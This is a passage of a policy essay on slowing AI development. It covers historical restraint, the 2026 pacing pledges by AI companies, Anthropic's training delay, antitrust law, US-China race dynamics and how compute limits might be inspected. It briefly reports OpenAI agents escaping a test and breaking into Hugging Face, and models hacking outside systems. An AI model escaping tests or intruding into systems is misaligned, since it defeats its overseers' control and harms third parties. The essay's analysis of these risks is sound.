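That is probably true, but forgotten cases may not help much in judging AI. People tend to forget technologies that nobody wanted very badly, and advanced AI is not one of them. Both surveys also looked for cases of restraint and did not count failed attempts, so even a complete list of successes could not show how often restraint works. The surveys do show that people don't always pursue a technology with a large potential benefit.

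Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues more broadly that economic forces are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. Like the late arrival of the maser, this delay was due to neglect rather than restraint, and it is a poor guide to a technology that already has many well-funded developers.

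### Where AI is similar

Like nuclear power, AI needs large, expensive facilities, which governments can find and license. But AI Impacts points out that an unfinished reactor is easy to recognise, while a data centre training a powerful model may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chips were doing.

Slowing use might also slow development less for AI than it did for nuclear power. Nuclear engineers needed to build plants to learn how to build cheaper ones, but AI companies can improve a model in the laboratory without selling it. A rule that covered only products might therefore leave the most dangerous research unrestricted.

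Partial restraint would be less useful for AI than for nuclear power or CFCs. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, and a few illegal CFC factories do limited damage to the ozone layer. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a policy that stopped most developers but not all could still fail.

Like AI, geoengineering has few clear rules, and one actor could use it to affect the whole world. But scientists were able to discourage geoengineering while the field was small and had no customers. AI has passed that stage, and many researchers have built careers in it. AI has also made money during its development, and Maas notes that countries and companies have found it easier to abandon projects that offered no useful products until they were finished. AI developers can also capture much more of their technology's value than the geoengineering company Stardust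 could.

The CFC treaty is the most practical precedent for an agreement on AI, because a few companies made most CFCs and governments could restrict trade with countries that didn't join. Advanced chips come from even fewer suppliers, so members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell them to countries that stayed out. The threat of trade restrictions worked for CFCs partly because countries outside the treaty had little to gain by continuing to make them. A country that expected advanced AI to give it a decisive advantage might accept the loss of trade, or try to make the chips itself.

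## The AI companies' promises to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of four rival AI companies publicly agreed that AI was improving too fast. Their actions since then are an ongoing test of whether competing companies can slow themselves down. By early December one of the four, Anthropic, had postponed the training of one model by at least six weeks.

Others had asked for a slowdown three years earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and that July Musk launched an AI company, xAI (also known as SpaceXAI). In the same month seven companies,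 including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would test models before release and protect them from theft. The promises did not cover how fast the companies would develop AI.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody had a good use for the extra time. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is reasonable for laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to work out how to inspect data centres and enforce a limit, and they didn't need an advanced model to begin. In 2026 the companies' own employees pointed out that such tools still did not exist.

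### What the companies said

The 1,171 signatories of the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The employees asked for less than the 2023 letter had. They wanted only a way to slow AI if that became necessary, and nobody who signed promised to slow down. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, hoped that the laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

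The same month, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* over the weekend of 12 September, days after a former Anthropic researcher had warned that AI could kill everyone. In January he had dismissed even a substantial slowdown, but now he wrote that companies had to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and he urged every company to act as if the incident had been its own.

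He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has and let them check whether it was keeping its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which did not require it to slow down.

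Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours, as Martin recounts in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview. Martin, a former Treasury official, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. If so, each gave up little by agreeing, because the difficult parts of the plan it endorsed depended on the others.

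Martin also finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent whatever can be invented. People who believe this see no point in an indefinite pause, but they can still support pacing.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general and ordered federal agencies that day to do the same. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

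1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its makers intend, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
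4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The executives also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord creates no legal duties, though it says Congress or regulators might later turn it into law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

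The signatories disagreed, at least about what remained to be done. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched products the same Tuesday that were meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant. While Sam Altman was presenting them, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

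The controls could still be useful, because a board committee that reads an outside auditor's report would find such warnings harder to dismiss. But a company could follow the whole accord and train its next model as quickly as before.

### What Anthropic did

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

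Anthropic wanted the time mainly to make the model better aligned and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety-related work. The delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells.

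Anthropic also promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a "first small step". By then outside evaluators had begun working with the company, as Amodei had promised in September.

He wants the law to go further and require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and admit embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve its successors. The government could block a company from training or deploying a model that had reached a dangerous level of ability without safety measures to match.

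Some readers doubted that the training delay was real. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished training some models and be refining them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick now that Amodei had made the promise so publicly. Evaluators inside the company might be able to settle the question, but outsiders can't easily do so because they don't know when Anthropic would otherwise have started training.

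### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the announced six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate.

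The gain is so small because Anthropic stopped a training run but not its research. Its staff and their AI systems can keep looking for better methods while they wait, and the model they eventually train will benefit from whatever they find.

The waiting period has a similar weakness. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. But the waits add up over several generations of models, so a short, repeated wait has more effect than a longer, one-time delay.

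*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stronger measure, a limit on the share of computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and independent auditors would check the figures. The chips freed by the limit would serve customers or run safety research instead of standing idle, so companies would keep some of the income from them.

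| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Anthropic is doing it | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before using each new model to improve the next | Anthropic is trying it | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
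| The same wait, but of 60 to 90 days | Amodei wants a law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones (Lifland); 126 days for superintelligence with a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean propose it | About a year for an intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

All of these numbers are uncertain. The estimates for waiting periods assume companies maintain the waits until AI has taken over AI research, and Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that it applies to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results do not independently confirm Lifland's. The group wants a pause and so has a reason to find weaker measures inadequate, although it credits the 14-day wait with a real effect.

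Amodei's proposals can also be judged by his own standard, which is harder to dismiss as partisan. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not add that much time, and by these estimates the waiting period he wants to make law would add less than half a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström, who wants the driver to stop, took the September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but thought after the second essay that 85 was closer.

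Slowing progress was not the main purpose of the training delay, so it would be unfair to judge it only by the days it adds. If 100 more people working on safety make the next model harder to steal and less likely to misbehave, the delay will have been useful even if advanced AI arrives in the same week it would have otherwise. In that case, though, the delay is better described as a safety measure than as pacing.

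In the autumn, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, as Ortutay reports. The training delay came too late to affect that estimate, but a delay of a few days is very small compared with a doubling of speed.

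OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published similar evidence about pretraining. Progress in reducing perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had accelerated remarkably over about a year. Perplexity tends to fall as models become more capable, and Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to push it below a common limit until they can better understand and monitor what AI does.

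Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit on perplexity would help, but less than other proposals. A company could evade the limit with a very capable model that predicts some text badly, for example because it never uses the letter Z. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture progress made after pretraining. Still, unlike the White House accord, this was a proposal to limit speed.

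### What investors wanted

AI shares fell in the week after the four companies called for a slowdown. Martin cites a projection that capital spending on AI will reach as much as 2.5% of the American economy in 2027. At that scale, building more slowly would hurt many people who have never bought AI shares, and it would give a government that wants economic growth a reason to discourage restraint.

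Anthropic and OpenAI were raising money while they called for caution. In a leaked prospectus for investors, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to Basu. It also warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company then raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

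Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his fears, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman did delay OpenAI's offering, until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The delay let it avoid daily scrutiny from stock market investors, but it still had to justify an enormous investment.

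Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, closing at $106.45. The week before, they had briefly fallen below the offering price of $83, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. One day's trading is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons. But the contrast with September suggests that investors fear a long slowdown across the industry much more than a six-week delay at one company. They may have concluded, as the AI Futures Project did, that the delay would hardly matter.

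AI companies have some room for restraint. A company can apparently spend weeks on safety without alarming its shareholders, and customers may even prefer a supplier that seems careful. Nobody has yet tested how investors would react if a company chose to stop being one of the leading AI developers.

### The race to the top

Amodei still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed otherwise. So he must think that Anthropic, at least, can stop, and "infeasible" can apply only to stopping everybody.

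Amodei's reason for staying in the race is what he calls a race to the top, in which Anthropic tries to show that careful practices are possible so that other companies will copy them. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar influence.

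The events of 2026 give this some support. Anthropic promised in September to admit outside evaluators, and later that month five other companies signed an accord that calls for outside auditors. But the Hugging Face attack and pressure from the White House could explain the accord just as well, and an auditor would not necessarily have an employee's access to a company. Admitting evaluators is also easy to copy, since a company can do it and keep racing.

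Amodei concedes that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that leading accelerates the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) builds on this concession to argue that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic pushes its rivals to race as well. Mowshowitz thinks this would not be worth it even if every company matched Anthropic's standards, because those standards are "still woefully inadequate". Amodei also says that a company can set an example from second place, so it is not obvious why Anthropic needs to be first.

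A commenter on LessWrong defended Anthropic by arguing that if nobody else will stop, Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by dropping out. As a rough illustration, the commenter assumed an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does.

The argument depends on how Anthropic's presence affects the other companies. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of building advanced AI first, its participation raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. If its presence also speeds up the race enough to lower every company's chance of a good outcome by seven percentage points, the benefit disappears. Nobody knows the real figures, and a company that believes itself unusually careful is badly placed to estimate them. The comparison also leaves out a pause that applies to everyone, which is what the AI Futures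 Project wants. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead over China allows, so it would probably require an international agreement.

Karpf objects instead that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way. The government would require every company to adopt practices that Anthropic already follows. Karpf also expects the embedded evaluators to fail without legal force. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who works beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there, and one who earns as much as they do will depend on the industry's money. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company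 Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed.

METR's report on Anthropic does not refute this, because the finding would hardly have worried potential investors, even though it was awkward for a company that says it wants to slow down. A finding that could delay a profitable release would be a better test.

The second essay, published after Karpf wrote, partly answers the charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. A government that could stop Anthropic from training a model would have real power over it. Amodei also opposes letting a federal law prevent states from passing stricter ones, a position that Mowshowitz strongly supports. Karpf's suspicion about motives is harder to answer, but a rule can be good for the public even if it also suits the company that proposed it, as with the mill owners who had selfish reasons for wanting one factory law for everybody.

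### Is it legal to slow down together?

Anthropic needed nobody's permission to delay its own model, but an agreement with OpenAI and Google that all three would wait might break American competition law. In September, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would require government support.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree to hold back a better product look much like a cartel. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

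Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already chosen competition, and an industry could not overrule that choice on safety grounds. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They could point out that the danger is far greater and that they would still compete on price and quality, but a court might still reject their case.

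Antitrust law is an obstacle to only part of Amodei's second step. American courts usually tolerate common safety standards that aren't a cover for limiting competition, so the meetings planned under the White House accord are probably legal as long as the companies discuss how to test models and not when to release them. The legal risk rises as an agreement comes closer to controlling speed, which is the part that would do most to slow the race. The accord doesn't reduce that risk, because a president's signature on a voluntary document does not exempt anyone from the Sherman Act.

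Congress could remove the obstacle by limiting the speed of AI development at every company, so that they would not need to agree on a limit among themselves, or by exempting agreements on pacing from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. Companies therefore have good reason to ask for legislation, but competition law is a poor excuse for doing nothing, since each company can still slow down alone and lobby for a law that binds the rest. A US law would not bind Chinese companies, however, and Amodei says that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of theirs.

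## The United States and China

A government can order the AI companies on its territory to slow down, but no one can order the governments of the United States and China to do the same. People who think advanced AI is inevitable therefore often base their argument on these two countries. They say that even if every American company wanted to stop, the US government could not let them while China continued.

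### Why a state might be unable to stop

The argument begins with military power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts fear AI might find a rival's hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that nothing could get through. Either could leave a country unable to retaliate, and so at its rival's mercy, however many warheads it owned.

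This fear can drive a race even if both countries only want to survive. Each has a reason to build superintelligence in case the other does, and each will see the other's precaution as a threat.

A promise to hold back on AI would help if the United States and China could check on each other, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are used to serve customers or to train a far more capable model. A country deceived about superintelligence might also be left with no way to deter an attack, unlike a country deceived about germ weapons.

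*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which a government could choose to race even if it knew that racing might kill everyone. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will then take the 10% risk. By the same arithmetic, a treaty that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10% would make restraint the safer choice.

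### Are they racing towards the same thing?

American politicians talk as if a race were already under way. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues also quote Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

There is less evidence that China is in the same race. According to Rendall and colleagues, its government does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also have not yet seen as much secrecy, or such tight control of technology, as in the nuclear arms race. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed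 and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation.

However, public behaviour is weak evidence about a secretive government. The Soviet Union hid a vast biological weapons programme for years, and China could try to hide an AI project too, though the project would need many chips. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that some people outside the United States also want to build AI that outperforms humans at most mental work. A government that doesn't share its companies' ambitions may still end up with the AI they build.

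The small gap between American and Chinese models is not enough to establish what China wants. Amodei says that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, although American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Chinese companies may keep up partly by learning from American models and published research, which usually costs less than making the advances first. If so, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the usual objection to slowing down would be weaker. If Chinese companies could advance just as fast on their own, they would overtake the United States within about a year of an American pause. Nobody has tested which possibility is closer to the truth.

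The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, but it has loosened the restrictions several times and has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips there under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently tried to race. Lobbying could also explain the loosening, since Nvidia wants Chinese customers.

### What the two governments did in 2026

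American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. China seemed to treat the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted to manage particular risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

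Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks at a summit in May 2026. When Xi visited Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the dialogue and channel seventh. It describes the dialogue only as a way to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. The White House's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses Trump's term "Super Intelligence" for AI.

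US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release. Ten days later, after another summit in Shenzhen, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement is broader than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.

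The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

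The channel could still prevent a war. If American AI agents broke into Chinese computers without orders, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick explanation from Washington might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack.

On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule on chips took effect. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to chips abroad. That estimate comes from unnamed sources, but if it is roughly right, chips limit how fast China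 can advance.

Some people in Beijing are worried about the technology itself. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not set policy, and it may be partly a message to foreigners, but it fits Xi's statement that AI must develop under human control. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) contrasts that statement with Trump's repeated dismissal of the danger.

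### The case for an American lead

Many people who want the United States to win also worry about safety. Aschenbrenner argued that if the United States had a two-year lead, it could stop for a year to make its systems safe and still finish first, whereas with a one-month lead it could hardly stop at all. Once its lead was secure, it could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He feared that if a dictatorship won instead, its rule might never end, because superintelligence would give it enormous power to coerce and manipulate people. In a 2024 essay, Amodei similarly called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

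This plan has an advantage over a treaty because it does not require anyone to trust Beijing. Chip controls fit the plan well, since they may lengthen the lead without negotiation.

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to slow down and use the extra time for safety. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. A lead of six to twelve months leaves little time to slow down, and a government that has described losing as a catastrophe will find it hard to slow down at all. Rendall and colleagues add that the current administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want.

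Negotiating from strength has also failed before. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs when it proposed the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union still refused. Like the Soviet Union, China could object that a freeze on AI would lock in the American lead. It might need something in return, such as access to chips or to the benefits of American models.

### The trap in winning

Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions behind the case for racing, but argue that, if true, they make racing extremely dangerous. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first.

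If China's leaders believed that the United States was about to gain permanent power over them, they would have a reason to sabotage or bomb American data centres first, even at some risk of nuclear war. They might not attack if they failed to grasp what superintelligence meant, but then they would not be racing either, and the United States would have no reason to hurry. They also would not attack if they knew nothing about the project, but its enormous data centres would be hard to hide. They might wait if they thought they could win, but a race that close would leave neither side time for safety. Spying does not solve the problem, because the American lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the model, and an attack becomes more tempting if they can't.

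A country that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it built. A lead becomes decisive only if AI improves too fast for rivals to catch up, which leaves researchers very little time to learn how to control it. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have as much power over other Americans as over the Chinese. Katzke and Futerman conclude that winning the race could destroy the American democracy it was meant to protect.

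An attack is far from certain. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to prevent a shift in power. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

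Katzke and Futerman think these dangers turn the race into a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as a stag hunt: each state prefers to hold back if it trusts its rival to do so. Their illustrative numbers give each state the following payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. So a state should hold back if *p* is above 1/9 (about 11%). This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

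The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If winning were worth 8, a state would hold back only if it were more than 33% sure that its rival would too. If winning were worth 12, the state would race however much it trusted its rival, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Aschenbrenner and Trump presumably think winning is worth much more than 2. They disagree with Katzke and Futerman mainly about what victory would be like, which inspectors cannot settle.

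Treating each state as a single player also hides differences between the interests of rulers and citizens. Concentrated power is a danger to most citizens, but a ruler who expected to hold that power might see it as a reason to race. The argument for restraint is therefore strongest for war and loss of control, which would hurt rulers too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

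### Promising not to use a lead

If the United States got far ahead anyway, it would want to persuade China not to attack. Patell and Guest propose what they call restraint, in which the United States would convince its rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. This is narrower than holding back from building AI.

A public promise by the United States not to crush a rival would be hard to believe. Breaking it would damage America's reputation, but a country that could dominate the world might not care. A sincere president could also change their mind or lose the next election. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to break the promise, such as technical limits on what its AI systems can do. Some of these measures depend on technology that nobody has invented.

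They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which China is unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get it first, or whether the United States would abuse it. The United States would then need to make a Chinese attack only somewhat less attractive, and perhaps only until China caught up. There is a partial precedent in the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a war.

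Private ownership of AI would not reassure China much. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. A promise from the US government would probably have to cover American companies' actions too.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement to hold back would need inspections, and *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) examines how they might work. Barnett, who is not the Mechanize co-founder of the same surname, is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to dangerous AI development. He considers an agreement to ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power. Governments would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and each side would inspect the other's.

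| What inspectors would check | What would help them | What could defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips | New factories in countries that refuse inspection |
| Chips already sold | Most are in relatively few large data centres | Smuggling and secret military sites |
| Large training sites | Satellites can see them, and they use a great deal of power | Training spread across many small sites |
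| What the chips are doing | Devices could tell training from ordinary use | Tampering, since the devices are still at an early stage |
| Whether a banned model still exists | Very little | Anyone can copy a model |

Peter Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because a country that deleted one would have no way to prove it. Training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

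Even the checks that work today will weaken as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Estimates of this improvement range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 of today's chips, 1,000 of them would be enough after about four years at the slower rate, or little more than one year at the faster rate. A group of 1,000 chips is much easier to hide, so the agreement would have to cover smaller and smaller sites until inspections became impractical.

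Governments could respond by restricting the research that makes training more efficient. Peter Barnett thinks they would have to if they wanted restraint to last more than a few months. Few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview them regularly and might notice if they disappeared to join a secret project. But this monitoring would stop working once AI systems could do the research themselves, and companies are trying to build such systems.

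Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. That was easier to believe in 2024. The companies that want to build superintelligence also sell AI to customers, and each new commercial model helps them build the next. Negotiators would have to decide where ordinary commercial progress ends and a superintelligence project begins, and they have barely started. Before the September talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

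American limits on exporting chipmaking equipment keep the supply chain concentrated, which would help inspectors, but they also give China a reason to build its own, which outsiders would find harder to track. Peter Barnett wants governments to limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power over the internet instead, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres. The November rule makes renting harder for Chinese customers. That may be justified if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but it could leave the United States knowing less about where China trains its models.

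Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on computing power can last, because people will probably be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware eventually. They would rather the two countries shared AI safety research. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet bomb to go off by mistake. Similarly, neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI. Sharing safety research is much easier than agreeing to slow down, but it helps only if somebody finds a solution before superintelligence arrives.

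### What would show whether an agreement is possible

The United States and China have no agreement to slow AI development as of 2026, but this is weak evidence that one is impossible, because the US government has not tried to get one. World leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today, as Peter Barnett admits. But the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply and still agreed to invasive checks on nuclear sites under the START treaties.

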